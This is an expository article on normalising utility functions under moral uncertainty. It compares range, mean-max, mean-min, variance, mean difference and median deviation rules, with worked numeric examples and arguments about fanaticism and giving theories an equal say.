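# Normalising utility functions under uncertainty about values, and when to normalise each one on its own

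## Why uncertain values need a common scale

In ethics and decision theory, normalising several utility functions means rescaling them so that one agent can add them together. A utility function assigns numbers to an agent's options, with higher numbers for better options. An agent has reason to add several functions when she does not know which one is right. Philosophers mostly discuss this situation as moral uncertainty, where each function represents a rival moral theory. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) opens with a woman who could spend £20 on a pleasant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may know every relevant fact about both options and still not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

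She has to act anyway, and the most widely suggested method copies the standard treatment of ordinary risk. The agent has a *credence* in each theory, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and her credences add up to 1. Each theory gives every option a *choice-worthiness*, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing that option if the theory is true. With utility functions u₁ to uₙ and credences p₁ to pₙ, an option A then scores

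p₁u₁(A) + p₂u₂(A) + … + pₙuₙ(A)

and the agent picks the option with the highest score. This sum is the option's *expected choice-worthiness*. An option can be a single act or a whole plan that fixes what to do in every situation that may arise.

My Favourite Theory, the policy of acting on whichever theory seems most likely, needs no common scale because it adds nothing up, but it ignores how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues describe a doctor, Susan, who thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare matters a good deal morally and that it does not matter at all. Her first option is permissible if it does not matter and extremely wrong if it does. Her second is slightly wrong either way. Her third is extremely wrong if it does not matter and permissible if it does. Most people would want Susan to take the second option, but she could never choose it by following a single theory,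 because no theory she finds at all plausible ranks it top. The policy also depends on how finely a person divides up her theories. Someone with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival will follow utilitarianism. If she then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30%, the rival becomes her favourite. The weighted sum avoids this problem, since 0.3u + 0.3u is 0.6u.

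Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, adds that the policy sometimes prescribes a series of choices with lower expected moral value than the opposite series, according to every theory the agent has credence in. He finds the same fault in several other approaches that avoid comparing values across theories, including some forms of normalisation, so the objection gives less support to the weighted sum than it first appears to.

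Averaging across moral theories can make sense even if moral truths, if there are any, are necessary truths with no real chance of being otherwise. The thousandth digit of π is also a necessary truth, yet a person who has not worked it out should value a bet that pays $1 if it is a 7 at about 10 cents. MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to treat moral ignorance differently, at least where the theories' values are comparable, but that condition is difficult to meet.

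### What a utility function measures

The numbers in a utility function carry less information than they appear to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) builds such a function from preferences over three holidays. Suppose you like Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff most. This ranking doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. You can find out by comparing a guaranteed trip to Bangkok with a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjusting the odds until you like both options equally. If that happens when the lottery gives a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok gets 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

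The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. You could also have put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, in which case Bangkok would get 4, still three quarters of the way up. Each new number is the old one multiplied by 4, plus 1. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if a person's preferences over lotteries meet a few consistency conditions, some utility function represents them, and any other function that represents them equally well is a positive multiple of the first plus a constant.

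In Arbital's *Utility function*, an agent assigns 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. A half chance of chocolate is then worth 4, vanilla for certain is worth 5, and a 70% chance of chocolate is worth 5.6. Doubling every number and adding 5 changes these three values to 13, 15 and 16.2, but their order and every choice the agent would make stay the same. The step from vanilla to chocolate also remains 60% of the step from nothing to vanilla. There is no fact about how much utility the agent got from the chocolate, because doubling the scale would double the answer.

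A *utility class* is the set of all utility functions that differ only by a positive rescaling and a shift, and so express the same preferences. The rescaling must be positive because a negative one would reverse the preferences. When an agent is unsure whether average or total utilitarianism is true, she strictly speaking has credence in utility classes, not in particular functions. No function in a class represents the theory better than the others do, and classes cannot be added together as functions can.

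Some moral theories only rank options, so the relative sizes of the gaps between those options have no meaning. MacAskill and colleagues think it plausible that Kant's ethics is like this. It would treat murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but neither gap would be wider than the other or equal to it. Such theories need something closer to a voting rule. The normalisation methods considered here apply to theories in which the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful.

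### Shifts and rescalings

Take two utility functions, u with credence p and v with credence q, and write S(A) = p·u(A) + q·v(A) for the score of option A. Now replace u with another member of its class, first by adding a constant c and then by multiplying by a positive number k:

p·(u(A) + c) + q·v(A) = S(A) + pc

p·k·u(A) + q·v(A) = S(A) + p(k − 1)·u(A)

In the first line, every option gains the same amount, pc, so the ranking stays the same. In the second line, the extra term depends on u(A), which varies between options, so the ranking can change. Because shifts don't affect the ranking, an agent who wants to add utility functions can ignore where each has its zero and needs to compare only the differences between options.

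The second line also shows that multiplying u by k has the same effect as multiplying the weight p by k. A theory's influence on the decision depends on both its credence and its scale, so if the scale is arbitrary, even carefully considered credences can't settle the decision until the agent fixes the scale. Only relative scale matters, because multiplying all her functions by the same positive k multiplies every score by k and leaves the choice unchanged.

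Nor does scale matter to every comparison. Option A beats option B exactly when

p·[u(A) − u(B)] > q·[v(B) − v(A)]

If A is better than B on both utility functions, A is the better choice overall, and rescaling either function by a positive factor cannot change that. The problem arises when A is better on one function and worse on the other, because the agent must then weigh a gain in one unit against a loss in another.

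### One person or a thousand

The standard illustration uses two closely related theories. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On average utilitarianism the ranking goes by wellbeing per person. Suppose an agent has 99% credence in the average view and 1% in the total view, and in an otherwise empty universe can create either one person with a wellbeing of 2 or a thousand people with a wellbeing of 1 each. She takes the numbers at face value:

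one person: 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 2 = 2

a thousand people: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99

The larger population wins easily, although the agent is almost sure that it is the worse outcome. It would still win if her credence in the total view were far smaller, as long as it was above 1 in 999.

It may seem that the calculation at least uses a natural unit, since both theories give the single person a value of 2. But that is a decision to match the theories at a population of one. Suppose the agent matches them instead at a population of a thousand, so that raising everyone's wellbeing by 1 in a world of that size counts equally on both. She must then divide the total view's numbers by 1,000. The single person now scores 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 0.002, or about 1.98, and the thousand people score 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1, which is 1. The verdict has reversed. No credence has changed, and neither has any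 preference within either theory. (The switch comes when she divides by a little over 10.)

A third theory, exponential utilitarianism, makes the problem worse. Under this theory, the value of an outcome is the average wellbeing multiplied by 2 to the power of the number of people. Hardly anyone would believe it, so we can set the agent's credence in it at 10⁻¹⁰², taken from her credence in the total view. She also has a third option, ten thousand people whose lives are worth 0.000001 each.

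| Option | Average view | Total view | Exponential view | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person at 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1,000 people at 1 | 1 | 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | about 10¹⁹⁹ |
| 10,000 people at 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | about 2 × 10³⁰⁰⁴ | about 2 × 10²⁹⁰² |

On the two serious theories alone, the third option would score about 0.0001 and come last. Adding the exponential view puts it first, by a margin too large for any ordinary consideration to overturn. Yet the agent could divide all the exponential view's numbers by 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ without changing the preferences they represent, and the view's contribution to the third option's score would drop to 10⁻¹⁰⁸. By choosing a smaller divisor, she can give the view any influence between these two extremes.

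The same problem arises with established theories. MacAskill and colleagues quote the philosopher Brian Hedden on a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. If current average happiness is 1, the policy loses half a unit on the average view and gains 6 billion units on the total view. An agent who equates the units should therefore adopt the policy unless her credence in the average view exceeds 99.9999999916%. Hedden calls this crazy and denies that a better choice of units would solve the problem. For any given fall in average happiness and any exchange rate between the units, the average view will dominate if the increase in population is small enough, and the total view will dominate if it is large enough.

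Not everyone treats this as a reductio. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that as the number of lives at stake grows, maximising expected moral value pushes an agent towards the options that the total view favours, even if she has low credence in that view, and they are inclined to accept the conclusion. Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, blames how the standard method assigns values to options under each theory. Whether a small credence in a high-stakes theory should decide the choice belongs to the discussion of equal influence. But even someone happy to let stakes decide needs a reason to think that the stakes are as high as the numbers suggest. The exponential view's numbers are no such reason, since any other utility function in the class would express that view just as well.

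### One agent instead of many

Economists ran into the same difficulty when they tried to compare utilities between people. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord present the two problems as formally analogous in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Alice's and Bob's utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice prefers coffee to tea twice as strongly as Bob prefers beer to vodka. Even if you and a friend ranked the three cities in the holiday example alike and were indifferent at the same odds, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the choice might range from living hell to a dream come true for one of you, and only from bad to quite bad for the other.

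The parallel lets writers on moral uncertainty borrow from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking. Theories take the place of people, and maximising expected choice-worthiness takes the place of maximising the sum of utilities. The agent weights each theory by her credence in it, whereas people voting in an election usually count equally.

A deeper difference is that people can bargain. They can hold out for better terms, make threats, or misreport what they want, and a good rule for combining their preferences has to cope with this. An agent who doubts her own values has no one to bargain with. She knows which theories she takes seriously and what each implies, so there is no gap between stated and true preferences to exploit. A rule might still have the formal defect that replacing a true utility function with a false one would bring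 about an outcome that the true one ranks higher. Among voters, that defect creates a reason to lie. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that resistance to strategic voting, which voting theorists prize, should carry no weight when one person is deciding how to act on her own moral doubts.

With bargaining set aside, she still lacks a way to fix the units. Some philosophers think that theories sometimes determine how their units compare, and others think they never do. Where nothing else fixes the comparison, she can adopt a *normalisation*, which is a rule that picks one utility function from each utility class, so that she has definite numbers to weight by credence and add. In an *individual* normalisation, the scale of each function depends on that function alone. In a *collective* normalisation, it may also depend on the other functions under consideration and on the agent's credences in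 them. If she normalises individually, she can start to take exponential utilitarianism seriously without revising the scales she has already given to the average and total views, though the new theory may still change what she ought to do. Under a collective rule, adding the theory may change those scales as well.

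## Rules that rescale each utility function on its own

Individual normalisations all work in the same way. The agent measures how far apart a utility function's values lie and then divides every value by that measurement. If s(u) stands for the measurement, or scale, of u, and s(v) for that of v, then option A scores

p·u(A)/s(u) + q·v(A)/s(v)

Each rule rescales every utility function so that some measure of it equals 1, and the rules differ only in the measure they use. Four equally weighted options are enough to show how this affects a decision.

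| Option | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | −16 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

You could think of u as a theory that permits A and C and forbids B and D, with no degrees of wrongness. On v, A and D are neutral, B is fairly good and C is a disaster. C can never win, because A is equally good on u and much better on v. D can't win either, as long as the agent has some credence in u, because A beats it on u and matches it on v. That leaves A and B. With credence p in u and 1 − p in v, A beats B when

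p·1/s(u) > (1 − p)·4/s(v)

Let r be s(v)/s(u), which is the number of units of v that the rule equates with one unit of u. Multiplying both sides by s(v) gives p·r > 4(1 − p), so A wins when

p > 4/(4 + r)

A rule therefore affects this decision only through its value of r. An agent who used the table's numbers as given would have r = 1, and would choose B unless her credence in u exceeded 80%. A larger r shrinks v relative to u, so she would need less credence in u to choose A.

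### The gap between best and worst

*Range normalisation* sets the gap between a function's best and worst option to 1:

s(u) = max u − min u

In the example, s(u) is 1 and s(v) is 4 − (−16) = 20. So r is 20, and A wins when the agent's credence in u is above 4/24, or 16.7%. If she also shifts each function so that its worst option is at 0, then v assigns 0 to C, 0.8 to A and D, and 1 to B. This is why the rule is also called zero-one or min-max.

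The zero-one rule is older than the debate about moral uncertainty. Economists who rescale each person's utility by this rule and add up the results call the method relative utilitarianism, and several have derived it from axioms about fair and rational social choice. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, list derivations going back to the 1990s and add two of their own, which differ over whether the best and worst options come from the current menu or from all possible options. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare the strength of different people's preferences. He also thought the rule was unfair, and took this as a reason not to equate wellbeing with preference satisfaction. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that Hausman fails to show that the rule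 is the only way to make these comparisons. The existence of other workable rules also counts against his claim.

Ted Lockhart brought the idea to moral uncertainty in 2000 as the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. He proposed that, within any one decision, an agent should treat the theories' most right options as equally right, and their least right options as equally right too. MacAskill and colleagues compare this to range voting, in which every voter scores each candidate from, say, 0 to 10 and the highest total wins. In their example, an agent has half her credence in each of two theories. Her three options are worth 10, 9 and 0 on one theory, and 0, 90 and 100 on the other. Without rescaling, the last option narrowly wins, with an expected score of 50 against 49.5 for the middle one. Lockhart's principle divides the second theory's numbers by 10. The middle option, which is nearly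 the best on both theories, then wins with 9 against 5 for each of the others.

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on normalisation with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, treats policies as the options and values each policy by the expected utility of following it. The range then runs from what the agent would get by making the worst possible decisions to what she would get by making the best. Outcomes that no policy could bring about don't affect the scale, however good they would be.

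In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Armstrong also restates several of the rules in terms of how much of your own utility you would give up. One such amount is what you would give up to make all the decisions yourself rather than leave them to a nemesis, someone who wants to minimise your utility function. If your function is v, the nemesis would choose C and you would choose B, so you would give up as much as 20 units. Range normalisation treats this amount as equal for every function. The comparison explains what the rule holds constant, but gives no independent reason to think the amounts really are equal.

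### The gap from the average

The other rules use the values in between as well. *Mean-max normalisation* sets the gap between the average option and the best one to 1, and *mean-min normalisation* does the same for the gap between the average and the worst:

mean-max: s(u) = max u − mean u

mean-min: s(u) = mean u − min u

The average of u over the four options is 0.5, halfway between its best and worst values, so its scale is 0.5 under both rules. The average of v is (0 + 4 − 16 + 0)/4 = −3. This is 7 below its best option and 13 above its worst. Under mean-max, r is 7/0.5 = 14 and the threshold is 4/18, or 22.2%. Under mean-min, r is 13/0.5 = 26 and the threshold falls to 4/30, or 13.3%. (The two gaps always add up to the range, here 7 + 13 = 20.)

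Both rules first appeared in the literature as objections to range normalisation, and neither person who raised them was recommending a replacement. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, criticised Lockhart's principle as arbitrary, among other faults. He asked why, if theories need equalising at all, we should equalise their maximum and minimum rather than, say, their mean and maximum.

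Amartya Sen made a similar complaint about the zero-one rule in 1970. He pointed out that it would be just as symmetrical to give the worst alternative 0 and make the utilities of all the alternatives add up to 1. His version is equivalent to mean-min when every function covers the same number of options. If v is shifted so that its worst option is at 0, its four values become 16, 20, 0 and 16. They add up to 52, which is four times v's mean-min gap of 13. The values of u add up to 2, which is four times its gap of 0.5. Both of Sen's scales are therefore four times larger, so r is still 26 and the decision is the same.

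Armstrong gives mean-max a natural interpretation in terms of ignorance. An agent who has no idea what her utility function is might as well pick a policy at random, which on average gets her the mean. If she learned the function, she could pick the best policy. The mean-max gap is the most she would give up, in units of the function, to find out what it is. If the function is v, she expects −3 from a random choice and would get 4 by choosing B, so the information is worth 7. Armstrong returns to this idea in *Best utility normalisation method to date*, where the quantity that matters is the difference in utility between a function's optimal policy and a random one.

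Mean-min also corresponds to a price, though a less natural one. It is what you would pay to have the decision made at random instead of by your nemesis. For v, this would raise the expected utility from −16 to −3.

### Measures of spread

The remaining three rules use measures of spread from statistics. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* introduces all three as new proposals. *Variance normalisation* sets the variance of a function's values to 1. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and since it is in squared units, the agent divides by its square root, the standard deviation:

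s(u) = √(mean of (u − mean u)²)

Every value of u is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation of u is 0.5. The four values of v are 3, 7, 13 and 3 away from their mean of −3. The squares of these distances average 59, so the standard deviation of v is about 7.68. So r is about 15.36, and A wins when the credence in u is above 20.7%.

This version of the idea comes from an unpublished manuscript by Owen Cotton-Barratt, and MacAskill and colleagues call the resulting method variance voting. An agent subtracts the mean from each value and divides by the standard deviation. Statisticians do the same to compare quantities measured in different units, and call the results standard scores, or z-scores. On v, B scores 0.91, A and D score 0.39 each, and C scores −1.69. On u, A and C score 1, and B and D score −1.

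Under *mean difference normalisation*, the agent draws two options at random, takes the gap between their values, ignoring its sign, and averages over all the possible draws:

s(u) = mean of |u(X) − u(Y)|, for randomly drawn options X and Y

Four options give sixteen ordered pairs if the same option can be drawn twice. For u, eight of the sixteen have a gap of 1 and the rest have a gap of 0, so the average is 0.5. For v, the six pairs of different options have gaps of 4, 16, 0, 20, 4 and 16, which add up to 60. Each of these pairs can come up in either order, so the average over all sixteen is 120/16 = 7.5. The ratio r is 15 and the threshold is 4/19, or 21.1%. Forbidding repeated draws would raise both scales by a third and leave r unchanged.

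The result is close to that of variance because variance also depends on the gaps between pairs of random options. Variance is half the average squared gap, so it gives wide gaps extra weight. For v, the average squared gap is 118, and half of that is the variance of 59 found above.

Mean difference also fits Armstrong's scheme of prices. Someone draws two options at random, and you say what you would pay to move from the worse to the better. The scale is your average payment. He notes that variance doesn't fit because it depends on the square of the utility.

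The last rule, *median deviation normalisation*, goes by the acronym MADAM in the literature, for mean absolute deviation around the median. It sets to 1 the average distance between an option's value and the median value:

s(u) = mean of |u − median u|

The values of v are −16, 0, 0 and 4. Their median is 0, and their distances from it are 16, 0, 0 and 4, which average 5. The values of u are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the agent can use any number from 0 to 1 as the median, and the average distance is 0.5 whichever it picks. The ratio r is therefore 10, and the threshold is 4/14, or 28.6%. This is the highest threshold of the six and more than twice the one under mean-min.

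### How far the rules disagree

The table lists the rules by threshold and shows the choice each leads to when the agent has 20% credence in u and 80% in v.

| Rule | s(u) | s(v) | r | A beats B above | Choice at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-min | 0.5 | 13 | 26 | 13.3% | A |
| Range | 1 | 20 | 20 | 16.7% | A |
| Variance | 0.5 | 7.68 | 15.36 | 20.7% | B |
| Mean difference | 0.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 21.1% | B |
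| Mean-max | 0.5 | 7 | 14 | 22.2% | B |
| Median deviation | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 28.6% | B |

At 20% credence, range normalisation gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.8 × 4/20 = 0.16, so A wins. Under variance normalisation, A scores 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and B scores 0.8 × 4/7.68, or about 0.417, so B wins. Some of the margins are slim, and at 21% credence she would choose A under variance but still choose B under mean difference. All six rules agree when her credence is below 13.3% or above 28.6%.

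Most of the disagreement between the rules comes from C, the disaster on v that nobody would choose. If C were one unit worse on v, r would rise by 1.5 under mean-min, by 1 under range, by about 0.85 under variance, by 0.75 under mean difference, and by 0.5 under mean-max and median deviation. The more a rule widens v's scale to include C, the smaller B's advantage of 4 becomes. If C were worth −30 instead of −16, the agent would choose A at 20% credence under every rule, even with A and B unchanged.

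Economists have long known that range normalisation has this feature. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that Kenneth Arrow observed in 1951 that the result can change when dominated alternatives (those worse than some other alternative for someone and better for no one) are added or deleted. Whether such options ought to matter depends on which options should set the scale, and choosing among these six rules does not settle that.

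The order of the rules in the table is specific to this example. If all the values of v had the opposite sign, so v had one very good option instead of one very bad one, r would be 26 for mean-max and 14 for mean-min. The other four ratios would stay the same.

### Functions that are constant

All six rules fail for a utility function that gives every option the same value. Its range and every other measure of its spread are 0, so the agent would have to divide by zero.

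Writers on normalisation treat constant utility functions in different ways. Lockhart says that when a theory rates all options equally right, the agent should treat them all as maximally right. Peitler and Schlag give an indifferent person a utility of 0 for every alternative, *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* leaves the function unchanged, and Armstrong excludes constant functions from the start. These amount to the same policy, because a constant function only shifts every option's score by the same amount.

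The agent may still give such a theory much of her credence. Suppose she gives 50% to a theory that is indifferent between all four options, 10% to u and 40% to v. The indifferent theory doesn't affect her choice, and her credences in u and v are in the ratio 1 to 4, so she should choose as if she had 20% credence in u and 80% in v.

The six rules allow no gradual transition between indifference and full influence. A function that gives B a value of 0.001 and the other options 0 looks almost constant, but each rule scales it up until it matters exactly as much as a function that gives B a value of 1,000 and the others 0. This is less odd than it sounds, since the two functions belong to the same utility class. A value of 0.001 can show that little is at stake only if it is small compared with something else, and the theory's verdicts on these four options provide no such comparison. An agent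 would have to look for one in other decisions.

### Two properties of every scale

That the two functions end up the same is no accident. Under each of the six rules, doubling all of a function's values doubles its scale, and adding a constant leaves the scale alone. In general, for any positive k and any constant c,

s(k·u + c) = k·s(u)

When the agent divides k·u + c by its own scale, the k cancels and only a shift remains, so she can start from any member of a utility class and reach the same decision. This is why variance normalisation divides by the standard deviation. Doubling v quadruples its variance, from 59 to 236, so an agent who divided by the variance would give 2v half the influence of v.

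The scales also depend only on the list of values, as long as the options carry equal weight. The agent can work out the range, mean or median of v from the values −16, 0, 0 and 4 without knowing which option has which value. Another function, w, gives −16 to A, 4 to C, and 0 to B and D. The two functions have very different implications for what to do, but all six rules give them the same scale.

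## Which rule gives theories equal influence

An agent choosing among these six rules needs a view of what a common scale should achieve. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, proposes a principle of *equal say*: theories in which the agent has equal credence should have equal influence on what she does. The motive is neutrality between theories, so whichever theory she is very confident in, her method for handling moral uncertainty should not generally recommend actions that are very bad according to that theory.

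A weighted sum can easily fail this test. Suppose she is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the other 0.0001% to a view on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. The natural way to compare the two is to assume that saving a life has the same value in both. A lie then counts in her sum as the loss of 0.000001 × 10¹⁰⁰, or 10⁹⁴, lives, so she may not lie even to save everyone on Earth. A theory she barely believes determines almost everything she should do, because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*.

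*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem formally and proves that maximising expected choice-worthiness is as fanatical as a method can be. In its example, a firefighting robot can protect one collapsed person in the right room or open the left room, which has a 50% chance of containing four people. A utilitarian theory with 99% of the credence assigns −1 to the left room and −2 to the right. A duty-based theory with the other 1% assigns −10,000 to the left and −1,000 to the right. The expected choice-worthiness is −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right.

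If the robot rescaled each theory over these two options, both gaps would become 1 and it would go left, by 0.99 to 0.01. Szabo and colleagues reject this solution because they think some theories really do make extreme judgements, as international law does in forbidding torture whatever the consequences, and they assume that the numbers already share a scale. They would instead replace the weighted sum with either an average that leaves out the most extreme evaluations or a median weighted by credence. The median avoids fanaticism entirely, but when there are only two theories it follows the one with more than half the credence, however much is at stake according to the other.

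Another objection is that theories don't need equal influence, because a theory, unlike a person, can't be treated unfairly. An agent can perhaps believe a theory less than they should, but nobody is wronged when the theory has little influence on a calculation. If little is at stake according to a theory, the agent should presumably represent it that way. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord raise this objection themselves, and they disagree with one another about whether equal influence has any bearing on how theories really compare.

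The objection is strongest if there is a fact about how the stakes compare across theories. An agent who still gives the theories equal influence is deliberately limiting some of them, much as a social planner might limit the influence of a "utility monster", someone whose preferences are vastly stronger than anyone else's. But if there is no such fact, it makes no sense to say that less is at stake on one theory than on another, so she misrepresents nothing by giving them equal influence. She needs some scale to act, and equal influence is at least a principled basis for choosing one.

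### Theories that mirror each other

The first test cases are pairs of opposite theories. On a *top-heavy* theory, most options are close to the best and a few are terrible. On a *bottom-heavy* theory, most are close to the worst and a few are wonderful. Suppose a top-heavy function t gives nine of ten options 0 and the tenth −10, and its opposite, b, gives the same nine 0 and the tenth +10. The two disagree only about whether the tenth option is much worse or much better than the others, so it seems that an agent should choose it exactly when she has more credence in b than in t.

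Four of the rules agree, but mean-max and mean-min do not. The average of t is −1, which is 1 below its best option and 9 above its worst. The average of b is 9 below its best option and 1 above its worst. Mean-max therefore divides t by 1 and b by 9, so the agent should choose the tenth option only if her credence in b is above 90%. Mean-min divides t by 9 and b by 1, which lowers the threshold to 10%.

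The same thing happens with any lopsided function, because negating it swaps the mean-max and mean-min gaps, as it did for v. Both rules lack the property that Armstrong, in *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, calls *utility reflection*, which requires a function and its negation to get the same scale. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject them for lacking it, because they see no reason to treat rare triumphs differently from rare disasters.

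Armstrong nevertheless long preferred mean-max. As he explains in *Best utility normalisation method to date*, it gives each utility function an equal opportunity to move the outcome from random towards its own optimum. An agent who was sure of t would gain only 1 by choosing well instead of at random, because nearly every option is fine. If she were sure of b, she would gain 9, because only one option in ten is good. On this view, a rule that equalises the benefit of being in control should treat t and b differently.

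This aim is coherent, but it is a strange interpretation of equal influence. Scaling up t's small gain to match b's large one also scales up t's disaster, until it counts nine times as much as b's triumph. This matters because b favours the disaster; if no other theory did, the scaling would do little harm. Armstrong also came to doubt the baseline, partly because a random policy includes options that none of the functions would favour.

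### Two clusters against rare extremes

The case against range normalisation compares two other kinds of theory. On a *bipolar* theory, options fall into two clusters, such as the permissible and the forbidden, with little difference within each. On an *outlier* theory, most options are roughly equal, but a few are extremely good and a few extremely bad.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord imagine that Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose value has an upper limit of ten billion happy lives and a lower limit of ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to the door, and she can save her family by lying. Under range normalisation, absolutism's gap between lying and not lying is as large as the whole gap between utilitarianism's two limits. Sophie therefore must not lie, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%.

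How much the other rules help depends on the options. Suppose that half of them break an absolute rule, one in a million is at each of utilitarianism's limits, and the rest are within a few lives of 0. Suppose also that a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, and that Sophie's lie would save four people. Then, by the earlier formula, she may lie if her credence in absolutism is below 4/(4 + r), where r is the number of lives that one lie counts for.

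| Rule | Lives that one lie counts for | She may lie if her credence in absolutism is below |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 20 billion | 0.00000002% |
| Variance | about 28 million | 0.000014% |
| Mean difference | about 80,000 | 0.005% |
| Median deviation | about 40,000 | 0.01% |

The alternatives do much better than range, as the argument requires. But on these assumptions, none of them lets Sophie lie when her credence in absolutism is 1%. Variance normalisation would let her lie only if extreme options were rarer than about 4 in 10¹⁶, and median deviation only if they were rarer than about 2 in 100 million. So the example counts against range, but it supports variance much less than it first seems to. How well any of the alternatives limits the influence of a theory Sophie hardly believes depends on how much weight the extreme options get, which the example doesn't specify.

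Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord find that intuitions about cases are not clear enough to decide between variance, mean difference and median deviation. They instead offer two formal arguments, each with its own precise definition of "equal say".

### Distance from indifference

The first argument is that a constant utility function has no influence on the decision, so we can measure a theory's influence by how far its utility function is from the nearest constant function. To give theories equal influence, the agent rescales their utility functions until these distances are equal.

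With two options, a utility function is a point on a graph, with the value of the first option on one axis and the value of the second on the other. The constant functions form the diagonal line where the two values are equal. A function that gives the options −4 and 1 is about 3.54 from that line, and one that gives them 3 and 4 is about 0.71 from it. The first therefore has five times as much influence until the agent rescales them. The same idea applies to n options, on a graph with n dimensions.

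The result depends on how we measure distance. Euclidean (straight-line) distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. We could instead add up the absolute differences, or take only the largest one. In the earlier four-option example, u had the values 1, 0, 1 and 0, and v had 0, 4, −16 and 0.

| Measure of distance | Constant nearest to v | Distance of v | Distance of u | r | Rule |
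|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −3, the mean | 15.36 | 1 | 15.36 | Variance |
| Sum of differences | 0, the median | 20 | 2 | 10 | Median deviation |
| Largest difference | −6, the midpoint | 10 | 0.5 | 20 | Range |

Each ratio is the same as the one the corresponding rule gave earlier. The general proof works by finding the constant nearest to the utility function. The mean minimises the sum of squared differences, the median minimises the sum of absolute differences, and the midpoint of the best and worst values minimises the largest absolute difference.

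The straight-line distance is the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the number of options. For v, that is 7.68 × 2 = 15.36. The paper's appendix leaves out the square root and says that the distance is the standard deviation. This error makes no difference when all the theories cover the same options, because the missing factor is the same for each theory and cancels out. It would matter to an agent who averaged these distances over decisions with different numbers of options, since decisions with more options would count for more.

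Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out that no standard measure of distance leads to mean-max or mean-min. This adds little to the case against those rules. Any such measure puts u and −u equally far from indifference, so the argument already depends on utility reflection.

Infinitely many other measures lie between the sum of differences and the largest difference. Proponents of the straight line argue that it alone treats all directions in the space alike, but they admit that the choice is partly a matter of mathematical taste. Their own explanation, in which each theory has equal credit to use on moving away from indifference, could even suggest a different choice. If moving one option's value by some amount uses one credit, we might expect moving two options by that amount to use two. The sum of differences works this way, and using it leads to median deviation. On the straight-line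 measure, with many options, the second move brings the total to only about 1.41.

### The power of a little credence

The second argument comes from the study of elections. A person's *voting power* is the chance that her vote decides the result, assuming every combination of the others' votes is equally likely. Theories have credences instead of votes, so Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord ask what happens when the agent moves a tiny amount of credence, p, to one theory, without knowing what the rest of her credences favour.

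Let S be the weighted sum before the change, and T the normalised function of the theory that gains credence. The new sum is (1 − p)·S + p·T. Suppose B was the best option on S, and A is better than B on T. The change makes A beat B when

(1 − p)·[S(B) − S(A)] < p·[T(A) − T(B)]

When p is tiny, this happens only if A and B were almost tied on S, with B ahead by less than about p times the gap between them on T. The chance of such a near-tie is proportional to the gap on T. If T puts A 16 units above B, the extra credence is four times as likely to change the choice as with a gap of 4. Near-ties between three or more options are so much rarer that they can be ignored as p shrinks.

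A theory's chance of being decisive, added up over all pairs of options, is proportional to the average gap in utility between two options. That average is the mean difference, so mean difference normalisation gives theories an equal chance of being decisive.

But being decisive isn't equally valuable in every case. For a utilitarian, it matters far more to get the right decision about whether a million people die than about whether someone gets a pinprick. We can take this into account by multiplying each chance by the improvement it would bring, which is again the gap on T. A gap of 16 then counts sixteen times as much as a gap of 4, and the total is proportional to the average squared gap. This is twice the variance, so theories get an equal expected benefit from a little extra credence under variance normalisation. (The agent has to measure the benefit on the same normalised scale that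 she uses to choose, since otherwise it would have no definite size.)

The proof relies on five assumptions about the agent's probabilities, both for the decisions she might face and for the values in S:

- Her probabilities for the values in S vary smoothly.
- The chance of changing a decision, per unit of added credence, stays below a bound whose average over decisions is finite.
- Swapping the labels of the options makes no difference to the probabilities, so S favours no option in advance.
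- Her probabilities rule out essentially no combination of values in S.
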